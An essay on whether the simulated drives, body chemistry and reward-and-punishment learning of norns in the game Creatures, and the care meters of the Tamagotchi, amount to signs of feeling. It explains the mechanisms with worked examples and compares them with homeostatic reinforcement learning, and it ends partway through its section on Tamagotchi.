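# Simulated drives, hormones and pain signals in artificial-life games: how to judge whether the creatures show signs of feeling

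## The games and the question to be judged

*Creatures* is a computer game in which the player hatches, raises and breeds norns, small furry animals that walk on two legs and learn to speak a little. Steve Grand, a self-taught British programmer, designed it for Millennium Interactive, a developer in Cambridge. The game came out of artificial life, a field whose researchers build working imitations of living things, mostly in software. It went on sale in Europe by the end of 1996 and in America and Japan around the middle of 1997, according to *The Creatures Global Digital Ecosystem* (1999). *Creatures 2* followed in 1998, *Creatures 3* in 1999 and an online add-on in 2001. The online store Steam has sold the main games since 2021.

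Most game characters follow scripts, but a norn acts on the output of a simulated neural network that learns and takes input from a simulated body chemistry. Its designers gave it internal variables for needs such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and they let punishment change what it learns. These features raise the question of whether anything bad happens to a norn when a player slaps it.

### Raising a norn

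The player never steers a norn. In Albia, the game's world, the mouse pointer becomes a human hand, which the player can use to carry objects, wave to catch a norn's attention, and reward or punish it. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) explained in *Creatures*, their technical report on the game, that stroking a norn generates a positive reinforcement signal and slapping it a negative one. In *Nine hours to live in Eden*, a review of the sequel, Sharples (1998) wrote that a click on the nose counts as a tickle and a click on the rear as a slap, and that players could easily hit the wrong end. Once a norn has learned some words, the player can also reward or punish it by typing "yes" or "no".

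A first session starts with an egg, and there is no score or way to win. Babyhood lasts about fifteen minutes, during which a new player has to find food, keep the hatchling out of danger and begin teaching it the names of things. Later dangers include poisonous plants, infections and grendels, a second species that attacks norns and spreads disease. Norns mate and lay eggs, and the young inherit a mixture of their parents' simulated genes. In Sharples' account, norns die after about nine hours of running time. Before the launch, The Independent's *The Creatures are coming* gave a maximum of 40 hours. The two figures need not conflict, since one is for the sequel and a norn's genes affect how long it lives.

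Sharples, a professor of educational technology, caught himself talking to the screen. He felt an urgent responsibility for what he called a "quasi-sentient pet", and that night he had his first dream about a computer program. His reaction is good evidence of the game's effect on a player but weak evidence that the norn felt anything. The designers, Grand and colleagues, had seen norns apparently cooperate over a ball and chase each other out of "unrequited love", but admitted that they could hardly tell how much of this was genuine and how much came from the observer's tendency to see human qualities everywhere. Not every player was tender towards the norns, and one put up a website of deliberately abused norns for others to download, as its maker recounts in *ARTIFICIAL LIFE*.

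The published sales figures differ partly because they refer to different dates. Mindscape, the American publisher, announced in a press release on 3 November 1997 (available on MobyGames' *Creatures* page) that it had sold more than 100,000 copies in the United States since late July. For autumn 1998, Times Higher Education's *The self-taught star* (1998) gives worldwide sales of 600,000 copies, while the fan-run Creatures Wiki gives a "likely" 450,000 by the release of *Creatures 2*. Neither source explains the basis for its count. Grand later wrote of "almost a million enthusiasts" in an undated essay, a figure that probably includes the sequels. The Independent's figure of half a million was only the distributor's forecast.

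Nobody has counted the norns. Grand and colleagues assumed that each user would run five to ten at a time, which would make three to six million for 600,000 copies. Grand also said that norns outnumbered the world's elephants five to one, which comes to around two and a half million, assuming about half a million elephants. All these estimates are extrapolated from sales, and they include norns stored on computers that were switched off. A norn's processing stops when the program does, so if slapping norns turned out to matter morally, the relevant number would be the norns actually running, which must have been far smaller.

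*Creatures* came out during a craze for virtual pets. PF.Magic's *Dogz* (1995) and *Catz* (1996) put a trainable cartoon pet on the computer desktop, and together they had sold close to a million copies by late 1997. The Tamagotchi, a Japanese virtual pet on a key chain, reached American shops in spring 1997. Simulated people appeared earlier, in *Little Computer People* (1985), whose player looked after the occupant of a virtual house, and found their largest audience with *The Sims* in 2000. Grand and colleagues reviewed the rival virtual pets of 1996 and concluded that none yet had genetically specified neural networks or an artificial biochemistry. The norns in *Creatures* have both, which makes them the natural test case. These parts at least resemble the ones involved in an animal's feelings, and the designers published a description of them.

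### Needs, feelings and evidence

A *drive* is an internal variable that represents a need and influences behavior more strongly as it rises. Hunger in a rat is a drive because the longer the rat goes without food, the more it will put up with to get some. In a norn, hunger is the level of one simulated chemical, and "the drive to avoid pain" is the level of another. Simpler games often use only a *need meter*, a number that falls over time until care or some action restores it, whether or not the character learns from it.

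*Homeostasis* means keeping internal variables near the values an organism or agent needs. A dog keeps its temperature within a narrow band by panting in the heat and shivering in the cold. If its temperature strays too far, the damage to its tissue will kill it. A norn can activate a shower, which lowers both its "hotness" and its "coldness", but these are numbers that matter only so far as the designers made something else depend on them.

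*Reinforcement* is a change in how likely an action is to recur, caused by what followed it. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often. A norn that eats while its hunger drive is high becomes more likely to eat when hungry again, but eating on a full stomach brings no such reward. Psychologists usually use the word only for changes that make an action more frequent, and call the opposite "punishment". Grand and colleagues use "reinforcement" for both, so in their terms a slap is also a reinforcement signal.

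So far, none of these words implies feeling. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, and few people think it feels anything.

Feeling involves *valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical paper about language models, Williams (2026) notes that pain, nausea, boredom, humour and the enjoyment of art all have valence, though they have little else in common. The soreness of a dog's cut paw is an animal example. There is no agreed example in games, although the publisher of *Creatures* promised on the back of the box that its animals would "display real 'feelings,' from hunger and pain, to frustration and sexual attraction". In *On Valence*, Carruthers writes that researchers increasingly think of valence as the *common currency* of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals, a single scale on which an animal can weigh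 food against danger or rest.

*Functional valence* is a state that plays the causal role of valence, whether or not it is felt. In the dog, it is whatever state the cut causes that makes the animal stop running, spare the paw and avoid broken glass in future. In a norn, the candidate is the state that follows a slap, because it makes the norn less likely to repeat what it just did. It is unclear how much of the role a state must play to count. Williams calls this a specificity problem: nobody knows which features of valence in humans are essential to it and which are accidents of being human. A loose definition would include any program that has a punishment signal, while a strict one might include only mammals.

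Butlin takes a middle position in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a set of slides from 2026. If past conditioning makes you turn left whenever you reach a certain junction, the junction causes the turn, but nothing in you need have judged the junction or the turn as good or bad. For Butlin, a valenced state has to pick out something (an action, a situation, a stimulus) and motivate a response for or against it, such as withdrawing from it or learning not to repeat it. He adds, with a question mark, that the state should feed into further thinking instead of causing the action directly. Whether this last condition is required matters for norns, because a creature that only acquires habits could meet the rest of the definition but not this condition.

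*Sentience* is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Most people think dogs are sentient, but nobody has shown that any game character is. On the view Williams describes, sentience requires functional valence, and the states must also be conscious.

An *indicator* is a property whose presence raises the probability of sentience or valence without proving it. Creatures that feel must be more likely to have the property than creatures that do not, or P(E | F) > P(E | not F), where E is the property and F is feeling. The higher the ratio of the first probability to the second, the stronger the indicator. If an injured hen keeps choosing feed that contains a painkiller and healthy hens do not, that is a fairly good indicator, since it is hard to see what the hen gets from the drug except relief. A tearful face on a game character is a very poor one, because an artist can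 draw it on a character with no needs. A norn's lasting avoidance of whatever it was slapped for falls somewhere in between, and a very simple learning rule might be enough to produce it.

### Alive, conscious, or able to fare badly

People who wrote about norns tended not to separate the questions of whether the creatures are alive, whether they are conscious, and whether anything goes well or badly for them.

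In a brochure quoted by Sharples, the developers wrote, "Because they are alive, you must teach them well". Grand and colleagues were more cautious in their technical report. They thought a case for life was plausible, but wrote that "we do not claim here that the creatures are alive". By April 2000 Grand was willing to claim it. In a passage on Stanford University's *Creatures* page, he told *New Scientist* that any self-reproducing or metabolic system could count as alive, and that norns reproduce and metabolise. In *Steve Grand on Virtual Life*, on the radio programme To The Best Of Our Knowledge, he presented norns as a way to explore what it means to be alive and what rights living creatures have.

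That last step does not follow. A bacterium passes Grand's test for life, and nobody thinks it cruel to kill bacteria. It is also doubtful that a norn passes. Grand and colleagues listed its metabolism among the systems that digital organisms do not need but that the public would expect to find. A norn's metabolism affects its energy level and behaviour, but does not build and repair the norn as a bacterium's metabolism does for the bacterium. The computer keeps the norn's data in existence regardless. Players also argued about whether norns are alive. In the discussion thread *Are they alive?*, Thomas J. Boschloo proposed a kind of Turing test in which people would secretly operate some norns, and the real ones would count as alive if observers could not tell the difference. But that would test how convincing a norn's behaviour is, which is a fourth question.

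A creature is conscious if there is anything it is like to be that creature. If plants and bacteria have no experiences, as most people assume, then something can be alive without being conscious. Consciousness may also be possible without valence, since one can at least imagine a mind that sees colours and hears sounds but finds none of it pleasant or unpleasant.

Things can go badly for a car without oil, but the question here is whether a state is bad for the creature from its own point of view, as an unpleasant experience most clearly is. One could argue that a creature must be alive to have such states, because only living, self-maintaining systems have anything at stake. But Butlin points out that animals have good and bad experiences about events such as reproduction, which lie outside their own upkeep. He adds that a non-living system could copy the internal processes behind those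 experiences, and that conscious experience depends on what is going on inside. The first point seems right. The argument depends mostly on the last, and someone who believes that real metabolism is among the internal processes that make experience possible will not accept that a program could copy them all.

So whether norns are alive matters less than the advertising suggested, though it could matter indirectly if experience requires life. The question with the most direct moral weight is whether they are sentient. On a widely held view, as Williams notes, sentience makes a being a *moral patient*, one whose interests count for its own sake. Some philosophers think a being can also qualify on other grounds.

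### The order of the assessment

Judging whether a norn shows signs of feeling should begin with its mechanism, because animators can make any character wince on screen. The first step is to find out what changes inside the norn after a slap and what that change then affects. The next step is to choose indicators. Someone who already knows the mechanism can easily pick indicators that the norn is sure to pass or sure to fail. The best protection against this is to take the indicators from work on animals and on valence in general, and to apply the same list to a norn, a Sim and a Tamagotchi.

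Scoring can begin only after that. Anyone who wants to rely on the score must first address objections to it, above all the worry that designers who set out to imitate animals will produce the indicators whether or not the creatures feel anything. The last question is how people may treat the creature. The score alone doesn't settle this, because people must also decide how much caution a small probability of suffering deserves, and because tormenting a norn might be objectionable for what it does to the player even if the norn feels nothing.

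## How a norn works and what a slap does to it

A slap changes a norn's neural network mainly through its body chemistry. Grand and colleagues described the network and the chemistry in a technical report before the game went on sale. Players later compared norns gene by gene using the Genetics Kit, a gene editor released by the game's makers, and their notes let us check the report against the released game. The two mostly agree, but they seem to differ on where the punishment in a slap comes from.

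### From senses to actions

The network has about 1,000 simulated neurons and about 5,000 synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons. Each neuron is little more than a number that rises with incoming signals and falls back to a resting level when they stop. The neuron sends a signal only while its number is above a threshold. The designers estimated that a world with ten creatures had to process 20,000 neurons a second, so each brain updated about twice a second. The neurons form nine groups, or *lobes*.

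A norn's senses leave out most of what real senses do, and the program forms no image. When food comes into a norn's line of sight, a neuron that stands for food becomes active. Zucconi's article on the game's AI lists 26 categories of object, and all small toys share one, so a norn has no direct way to learn that one ball is forbidden and another allowed.

Two lobes determine what the norn attends to. Signals from nearby objects add up over time, and the categories of object compete. The norn looks at the winner and directs its next action at it. A noun typed by the player can change which category wins. In the circuit Zucconi describes, the attention lobe takes input from objects and nouns but not from drives such as hunger and pain, so food is no more noticeable to a starving norn than to a full one.

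The perception lobe then gathers about 128 inputs, including the object of attention, the last verb the norn heard and the norn's drives. The released game uses thirteen drives: pain, need for pleasure, hunger, coldness, hotness, tiredness, sleepiness, loneliness, crowdedness, fear, boredom, anger and sex drive. Other inputs signal simple events, such as bumping into a wall. One of them means "I've been slapped", so the rest of the brain can respond to a slap separately from any pain it causes.

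The *concept lobe* has 640 cells, about two-thirds of the brain. Each cell fires only when all of its inputs are active. One cell might stand for "hungry, looking at food, and the food is near". Grand and colleagues allowed up to four inputs per cell, but the limit in the released game is three. Zucconi adds that only one of these can be a drive, so no single cell can stand for being hungry and in pain at once.

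The importance of these combinations is clearer when a norn can't form them. In *A belated genetics dump* (2021), a player inspected the genome of a norn named Bill and found a mutation that limited his concept cells to one input each. Bill could register hunger and food, but no single cell could register both together. His descendant Carlos inherited the mutation and ate badly, and the player suspected a connection. One case is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the design of the norn brain.

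The decision lobe is at the end of the chain and has 16 cells, each of which can stand for one action, though the game leaves a few unused. According to Zucconi, each cell receives 256 connections from the concept lobe, and together these make up about four-fifths of all the connections in the brain. Half of them are *excitatory* and raise the cell's total, and half are *inhibitory* and lower it. The norn performs the action with the highest total on whatever it is attending to. "Push" has several uses, since a norn eats by pushing food and mates by pushing another norn.

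### How a connection learns

Most of the learning happens in the connections between concept cells and decision cells. Each connection has a *short-term weight*, which scales the signals passing through it, and a *long-term weight*. Reward or punishment changes the short-term weight at once. The two weights then drift towards each other, the long-term one more slowly, so it acts as a running average of many episodes. The designers wanted a bad experience to discourage a norn from an action strongly at first but only slightly in the long run, because the situation might not always be as bad as the first time.

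The chemicals that carry reward and punishment reach the whole lobe, so the designers gave each of its thousands of connections a *susceptibility* to determine which ones the chemicals change. A connection's susceptibility rises when it carries a signal to a decision cell that is firing, meaning that it links the norn's present situation to its present action. The susceptibility then decays exponentially. A prompt slap changes the connections behind the action it punishes because they are still sensitive, while a late one mostly changes the connections behind whatever the norn has done since. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, call such a fading record an eligibility trace.

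According to Grand and colleagues, reward strengthens a norn's excitatory connections and punishment strengthens its inhibitory ones. A slap therefore leaves in place whatever drew the norn to the action and strengthens an opposing influence. Zucconi, by contrast, writes that a bad outcome weakens the connections that led to the action.

Connections can also move. Repeated reinforcement strengthens a connection and disuse weakens it. When its strength reaches zero, the connection detaches and can attach to another cell. The designers needed this because 128 inputs allow about eleven million combinations of up to four, far more than 640 cells can represent. Cells that are repeatedly reinforced keep their combinations, and the others become free for new ones. A norn therefore tends to keep the distinctions that have affected its rewards and punishments.

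### Chemicals, hormones and a missing system

A chemical in a norn has only two properties, an identifying number and a concentration. The norn's genes determine what the chemical does through three kinds of component. An *emitter* releases a chemical in response to a value elsewhere in the norn, such as the output of a sense. A *reaction* turns chemicals into others in a fixed ratio. A *receptor* sets a value in the brain or body according to a chemical's concentration.

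Receptors connect a norn's chemistry to its drives. One receptor sets the level of the sleepiness drive according to the concentration of a chemical also named sleepiness, and the brain receives that level as an input. In *Seven genetic mutations* (2015), a player describes a norn with a mutation that inverted this receptor. The player thought a high level of the chemical would no longer give the norn a strong drive to sleep.

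Grand and colleagues called part of this system "hormonal". A signal between neurons travels along one connection, but a chemical can affect any part of the norn that has a receptor for it, much as a hormone in the blood can act on distant organs. Norn chemicals hold the levels of the drives, carry reward and punishment to the synapses and control how quickly unused connections weaken. The game also has a chemical called adrenaline, which extreme boredom can release. In Forest norns, a later official breed, adrenaline speeds up ageing.

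The designers left out chemical control of arousal, the brain's general level of alertness. When an animal is in danger, its heart speeds up, its attention narrows and it may stop feeling hungry for a while. Grand and colleagues noted that a norn's chemistry could support something similar, and they were waiting to see whether it would evolve. In the original design, pain raises one of the brain's inputs and starts the learning process described below, but it does not change how the brain handles everything else.

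A norn's metabolism turns starch from food into glucose, which the norn either burns for energy or stores as glycogen. In the first game, a norn's life depends almost entirely on its glycogen, and it dies if it runs out. Whether a simulated metabolism counts as a real one is discussed under the objections to the score.

### What the genes set

The designers' first workable genome had about 320 genes, and Creatures Community Chat's *Mapping the Norn genome* (2012) counts 333 in a female Forest norn. Genes build lobes, receptors, emitters and reactions. Traits such as fearlessness and disease resistance come from how these parts work together and have no genes of their own. Some genes switch on only at a certain age, such as puberty. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes with a few mutations, so they can differ from their parents in brain wiring or in what rewards them.

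A norn's genes determine which events are rewarding. In most norns, a chemical that lowers boredom reacts with boredom to produce reward. *Seven genetic mutations* describes a norn named Aladdin in which the chemical that lowers hunger reacted with boredom instead, so eating while bored was rewarding. The Creatures Wiki describes the Confused Norns, a fan-made breed for *Creatures 2* in which a slap lowers the need for pleasure and a tickle causes pain. Their faces show shock when their chemistry corresponds to happiness. The label "pain" on a chemical is therefore no evidence that anything bad is happening, so we have to look at what the chemical does in that particular norn.

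A newborn norn would do badly if it had to learn everything from scratch, so some genes give it instincts. Each instinct gene specifies a situation, an action and usually a dose of reward or punishment. In the standard genome, one instinct gives 255 units of reward for choosing "push" on food when hungry, and another gives 177 units of punishment for staying put when bored. Zucconi counts 19 instincts in the first game, 11 of which make the norn obey spoken commands. The norn processes its instincts while it sleeps, as if it had just lived through each situation. The chemical that trains a norn to avoid something can therefore be active while the norn is asleep and nothing bad is happening to it.

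### The two reactions at the center

Learning in a norn depends on two chemicals called Reward and Punishment, with capitals here to set them apart from the ordinary words. According to Grand and colleagues, events in the world do not produce either of them directly. An event releases chemicals that raise or lower drives, and Reward and Punishment are by-products of two reactions:

DriveRaiser → Drive + Punishment

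DriveReducer + Drive → Reward

In the first reaction, a raiser turns into the drive plus some Punishment. If a norn walks into a wall, for example, the collision releases 25 units of pain raiser, which become pain and Punishment. In the second, a reducer combines with the drive, which uses up both and produces Reward. If the drive is at zero, the reducer has nothing to react with and produces no Reward.

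*Genetics Discussion* (2011) is a series of blog posts on norn genetics. Its post on Wood norns, a fan-made breed, lists the second reaction for all thirteen drives in the standard genome. In each case, one unit of reducer and one unit of drive make one unit of Reward, so the Reward from an event is at most the smaller of the two amounts. The reactions are fast, with a rate setting that corresponds to about 0.4 seconds, according to Creatures Community Chat.

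All thirteen drives produce the same two chemicals, Reward and Punishment, so neither chemical's presence at a synapse shows whether food, warmth or company caused it. The norn can still learn different things about each, because different concept cells are active when it eats and when it warms up.

Players also found in the released genome that Reward quickly turns into two other chemicals, one called Reinforcement and one that exists mainly so that monitoring tools can display it. *Seven genetic mutations* tentatively concludes that Reward trains the decision lobe and Reinforcement trains the concept lobe. A norn named Fandom had a mutation that blocked the conversion. Unconverted Reward has a half-life of about 52 years, so in Fandom it would build up and keep rewarding him for whatever he did.

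### What a slap does

Grand and colleagues wrote that slapping a norn generates a punishment signal, but also that events do not produce Punishment directly. Both statements can be true if a slap releases pain raiser and the first of the two reactions then produces Punishment.

The released game seems to do more than that. In the standard genome, as listed in the post on Wood norns, a pat from the player's hand releases 64 units of a chemical that lowers the need for pleasure and 16 units each of chemicals that lower pain and loneliness. It also releases 16 units of Reward directly, which departs from the plan. According to an unsourced entry in the Creatures Wiki, a slap from the hand causes "pain and punishment", whereas a slap from another creature usually causes pain. If the entry is right, the hand adds a direct dose of Punishment to the Punishment that comes with the pain. This is likely,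 given how the pat works, but it is less well documented than the effect of a pat.

A slap also changes chemicals named after emotions. According to a post in *Genetics Discussion* (2011) on Ron norns, another official breed, all norns become frightened and angry when slapped, and the standard slap gene creates more fear than anger.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how this changes behavior. A norn stands next to a weed, and a concept cell for "weed nearby" fires at a strength of 100. The cell has an excitatory connection to "push" with a weight of 0.6 and an inhibitory one with a weight of 0.1, so "push" gets 60 − 10 = 50. "Retreat" gets 40 from the same cell, so the norn pushes the weed. The player then slaps the norn.

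Suppose the slap releases 20 units of pain raiser and 10 units of Punishment. The raiser becomes 20 units of pain and 20 of Punishment, which, with the 10 already released, makes 30 units of Punishment. The connections between "weed nearby" and "push" were just used, so their susceptibility is high, say 0.9. If each unit of Punishment adds 0.01 times the susceptibility to the inhibitory short-term weight, the weight rises by 30 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.27, from 0.1 to 0.37. The total for "push" falls to 23, and the norn retreats.

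The effect then fades. The short-term weight gradually falls back while the long-term weight slowly rises, and they might meet at 0.16. "Push" now has a total of 44, which is enough to exceed "retreat" again. A second slap temporarily adds another 0.27, after which the inhibitory weight settles at 0.22.

| Moment | Total for "push" | Total for "retreat" | What the norn does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first slap | 60 − 10 = 50 | 40 | Pushes the weed |
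| Just after it | 60 − 37 = 23 | 40 | Retreats |
| After the weights settle | 60 − 16 = 44 | 40 | Pushes the weed again |
| After a second slap and settling | 60 − 22 = 38 | 40 | Retreats |

With these numbers, one slap stops the norn for a while, and two slaps leave a lasting aversion. If the first slap came late, when the susceptibility had fallen to 0.2, it would add only 0.06 to the inhibitory weight, and the norn would keep pushing the weed. If the norn had meanwhile walked over to some food, the connections behind that approach would be the susceptible ones, and the slap would mostly teach it to avoid food.

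Other concept cells would be firing along with "weed nearby". They might stand for "bored, and looking at a weed" or simply "something is near me", and the slap changes the connections from all of them. Grand and colleagues intended this, because it lets a norn apply old lessons to new situations that share some features with the old ones. But a norn slapped for pushing a weed may also become slightly less willing to push other things near it, and further rewards and punishments have to correct the mistake.

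While this learning goes on, the 20 units of pain act as a drive. Concept cells that include pain or fear can now fire, and they may favor different actions. The norn's behavior just after a slap therefore depends on both what it has learned and its current state. Its walk can also change, because separate genes set how a norn moves when it is tired, angry or in pain.

The pain then fades at a rate set by another gene, without producing any Reward. A pat removes some of it sooner and does produce Reward. With the real figures, a pat gives a norn with no raised drives only the 16 units of direct Reward. A norn that is in pain, lonely and short of pleasure can get up to 16 + 64 + 16 + 16 = 112 units, seven times as much. A player who slaps a norn before patting it therefore makes the pat more rewarding.

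### The same meal for a hungry norn and a full one

Eating is an example of the second reaction. To use illustrative numbers again, a meal releases 40 units of hunger reducer, and the small effort of getting to the food releases 8 units of tiredness raiser.

A hungry norn has a hunger level of 60. When 40 units of reducer react with 40 units of hunger, they make 40 units of Reward. The effort adds 8 units of Punishment, so Reward exceeds Punishment by 32 units. A full norn has a hunger level of 5, so only 5 of the 40 units of reducer react, and they make 5 units of Reward. The effort still adds 8 units of Punishment, so Punishment exceeds Reward by 3 units.

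The norn can learn both lessons because different concept cells are active in the two cases. The cell for "hungry, with food nearby" fires only before the first meal, and its link to "push" gets stronger. The cell for "food nearby" fires both times and is followed by mixed results. As long as the more specific cell fires more strongly, the norn learns to eat when hungry and to leave food alone when full. Bill could not have learned this, because he had no cell that could combine hunger with food.

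The standard genome has a similar reversal for play. According to *Gen 1 genetics overview males* (2011), pushing or pulling an object releases 3 units of tiredness raiser and 16 of boredom reducer. A bored norn gets 3 units of Punishment and up to 16 of Reward from a toy. If it isn't bored at all, it gets only the Punishment.

### Does getting hungry punish a norn?

If every rise in a drive produced Punishment, a neglected norn would be punished continuously just for getting hungry. It would also learn, uselessly, to avoid whatever it happened to be doing at the time.

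The standard genome contains a reaction that turns hunger raiser into hunger and Punishment. The post on Forest norns in *Genetics Discussion* (2011) also lists the two reactions that tie hunger to the norn's energy store. When glucose turns into glycogen, the reaction releases hunger reducer, which then makes Reward if the norn is hungry. When glycogen turns back into glucose, the reaction adds hunger directly, without using the raiser, so it produces no Punishment. Similarly, an emitter adds boredom directly to a norn that is awake.

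On this evidence, the slow rise of hunger between meals does not punish a standard norn. The blogger seems to have thought otherwise, and praised Forest norns because they "aren't punished for raising drives that go up on their own over time". Forest norns do lack Punishment in the reactions that involve raisers of hunger, tiredness, sleepiness, boredom and the need for pleasure, though they keep it for pain. The change matters whenever an event releases one of those raisers, as pushing a toy releases the one for tiredness. It would not affect hunger that comes from using up glycogen, because that hunger never involved a raiser.

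A starving norn still has a high hunger drive, which influences its choices and makes food more rewarding, but hunger doesn't train it the way a slap does. The scoring will have to cover both drives and the dose of Punishment that the hand delivers directly, since checking for only one would miss the other. Whether either amounts to valence has to be judged as part of that scoring.

Hunger can also fall without Reward. Purple Mountain norns, the first official breed with a genome of its own, have an extra reaction that cancels hunger and produces nothing. Another *Genetics Discussion* (2011) post describes this reaction and finds no good reason for a separate gene. Even in standard norns, part of the Reward for a meal depends on digestion, which is much slower than the drive reactions. Glycogen, for instance, takes up to 80 seconds to break down. If storing glucose takes about as long, some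 of the Reward would arrive after the connections that led to eating had become less susceptible, and it would partly reinforce whatever the norn did after its meal.

### The later games

*Creatures 2* kept the general plan. Brummet's *chem list*, a side-by-side table of the two games' chemicals, lists the first nine drives, from pain to crowdedness, under the same names and numbers in both. The sequel gave norns organs that could be damaged individually, more realistic digestion, and 44 instincts instead of 19.

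*Creatures 2* also shipped with a fault in the norns. Players found that they could not teach norns to eat, or that norns forgot how as they aged, and called this "One Hour Stupidity Syndrome". The publisher and several players produced corrected genomes. TV Tropes, which anyone can edit, attributes the fault to an excess of reward and punishment signals. That is a weak source, but the explanation is plausible, because if strong signals kept pushing many connections up, the differences between good and bad actions would disappear. According to the Creatures Wiki, the official update did not satisfy everyone, and many breeders switched to genomes made by fans. An observation of "a *Creatures 2* norn" may therefore refer to any of several different brains.

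*Creatures 3* split hunger by type of food, with separate drives for protein and fat. A player's diary from that generation of the game, *The most boring colortrue creature ever* (2021), shows how much the effect of a slap can vary. Gaius, a geat (another species), kept hitting a norn. The player slapped him repeatedly to no effect, then looked at a graph of his chemistry. Tickling him had produced a tall spike of reward, but three or four slaps together produced only a small bump of punishment. The next time Gaius hit a training dummy, the player injected him with a full dose of punishment, which seemed to stop him.

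Gaius is only one animal, and we don't know from the diary why slaps had so little effect on him. But in his case the slap and the learning signal occurred separately. He was slapped many times with little Punishment, then injected with a large dose of Punishment without being slapped. The injection changed his behavior, although a spectator would have objected to the slaps.

### Comparison with homeostatic reinforcement learning

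The norn's design resembles a later theory of why animals find things rewarding. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in the 2010s, reward is the reduction of a drive:

*r* = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

Here *D*ₜ is the total drive at one moment, *D*ₜ₊₁ is the total drive at the next, and β is a positive number that sets the scale. Total drive measures how far the body's internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, are from their ideal values. *r* is positive when an action brings the body closer to the ideal and negative when it takes the body further away.

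The formula explains why an animal that seeks reward also keeps itself alive. Suppose it cares less about later rewards, and multiplies each by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step it has to wait. Adding up all its future rewards gives

β[*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)]

The animal cannot change its present drive, *D*₀, so it can make the sum larger only by keeping its future drives low. Maximizing reward is therefore the same goal as staying as close as possible to the ideal state.

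The norn's two reactions follow the same idea, with Punishment in the place of negative reward. In the released game, though, Reward and Punishment depend on how a drive changes as well as on how much:

| Event | Effect on a standard norn | Reward by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Eating when hungry | Reward | Positive |
| Getting hungry as glycogen runs down | Neither chemical | Negative |
| Pain fading by itself | Neither chemical | Positive |
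| A pat when no drive is raised | 16 units of Reward | Zero |

As a result, a norn can make a net gain by getting hungry and then eating, because it receives no Punishment for getting hungry but earns Reward by eating. When an animal under the formula gets hungry and then eats until it is back where it started, its gains and losses cancel out, apart from the discount for waiting. The total Reward a norn has received is therefore a poor measure of how well its needs have been met.

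The theory also measures distance from an ideal in both directions, so overeating moves the body away from it again. In the meal example, the full norn had a hunger level of 5 and ate a meal worth 40. Under the formula, an animal would go from 5 units below its ideal to 35 above it, for a reward of β(5 − 35) = −30β. The norn gets 5 units of Reward for the same meal, leaving aside the effort, and nothing for the excess. The designers had to use two drives where they wanted limits on both sides. Hotness and coldness are separate chemicals, and a norn can in theory be very hot and very cold at once, according to Creatures Community Chat's *Creatures 1* (2012).

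The formula also gives a single number, positive or negative, while a norn has two chemicals that act on different connections. If an action brings 40 units of Reward and 40 of Punishment, the opposing connections both get stronger, and their effects cancel only when the decision cell adds up its inputs. An event that brought neither chemical would not change the connections.

The norn also lacks a learned prediction of reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains what counts as reward, and researchers usually combine it with a rule for learning from *prediction errors*. An agent that uses such a rule estimates the value *V* of each situation, meaning the reward it can expect from there on. When it moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it learns from

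δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

δ is the difference between how things turned out and what the agent expected. If the agent fully expected a meal worth 40 and gets it, δ is zero and it learns nothing from eating. If the meal doesn't arrive, δ is negative even though nothing has happened to the agent's body.

A norn's weights record which actions have worked in which situations, so they contain something like a memory of past value. But they only influence what the norn does next, and nothing compares them with the Reward that arrives. If the norn is equally hungry each time, the hundredth identical meal produces as much Reward as the first. An empty food dispenser produces no Punishment for the missing meal, however often it held food before. A sight or sound that regularly comes before food also doesn't become rewarding in itself, though it would for an agent that learns from δ. The norn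 can connect that sight or sound with an action only if the Reward arrives before the susceptibility has faded. Grand and colleagues acknowledged such limits, calling their reinforcement mechanism "primitively Behaviorist".

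## What needs do in other virtual pets and simulated people

A norn's hunger influences what the norn does next, and relieving that hunger trains the norn's brain. Plenty of other games have a number called hunger, but in many of them it has only one of these effects, or neither. It therefore makes more sense to sort games by what their needs do than by what those needs are called.

A *display meter* affects what the player sees and when the character gets sick, grows up or dies, but not what the character chooses to do. A *choice need* is part of the score the character uses to pick its next action. A *training signal* changes what the character tends to do in similar situations later. It may come from a need, such as when eating relieves hunger, or from the player, such as a slap. A variable can have more than one role. For example, a norn's hunger is a choice need, and relief from that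 hunger is a training signal.

A fridge that looks full but is always empty can separate three kinds of simulated hunger. If hunger is only a display meter, the character won't go to the fridge. If hunger affects what the character chooses to do, it will keep going back, because it is still hungry and the fridge still looks full. If failed meals also affect what it learns, it will try the fridge a few times and then look elsewhere.

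### Tamagotchi: hunger as a display meter

Bandai released the Tamagotchi in Japan on 23 November 1996, according to the Tamagotchi Wiki, at about the time *Creatures* reached European shops. It is an egg-shaped toy with a small screen and three buttons, and its program is simple enough for hobbyists to work out. One hobbyist, rhubarbtart, spent a month or two of 2023 running the original model's program in an emulator and watching which numbers in memory changed. Another fan, KuchipatchiPod, reports in *Tamagotchi P1/P2 Evolution Guide* on raising five pets at a time and treating each one differently in a single respect. A later poster in the same forum thread listed figures taken from the program but had only spot-checked them. The experiments and the code mostly agree, but they differ on details such as whether two or three mistakes by the player put a young pet on the worse path.

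Hunger and happiness each appear as a row of four hearts. According to figures from the program, a pet in the child stage loses a hunger heart every 50 minutes, so a full row is empty after 200 minutes. When a row is empty, the toy beeps, and the player feeds the pet or plays a guessing game with it to restore its happiness. If the player ignores the beep for too long, the program adds one to a count of care mistakes. The toy also beeps when the pet needs nothing, after the pet has lost a set number of hearts (six in the child stage). The player is supposed to scold the pet for this, and each failure to scold it adds one to a count of discipline mistakes.

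At the end of a stage, the program compares the two counts with fixed limits to determine what the pet becomes. The best-raised pets become Mametchi, which loses a hunger heart every 81 minutes, while the worst-raised become Tarakotchi, which loses one every 45 minutes. Nyorotchi, another product of poor care, can fall sick after 6 hours, compared with 65 hours for Mametchi. A pet dies once it has been sick three times in a single stage. *The deeper questions of Tamagotchi life* reports the same kind of counts, with different limits, in the program of a later model.

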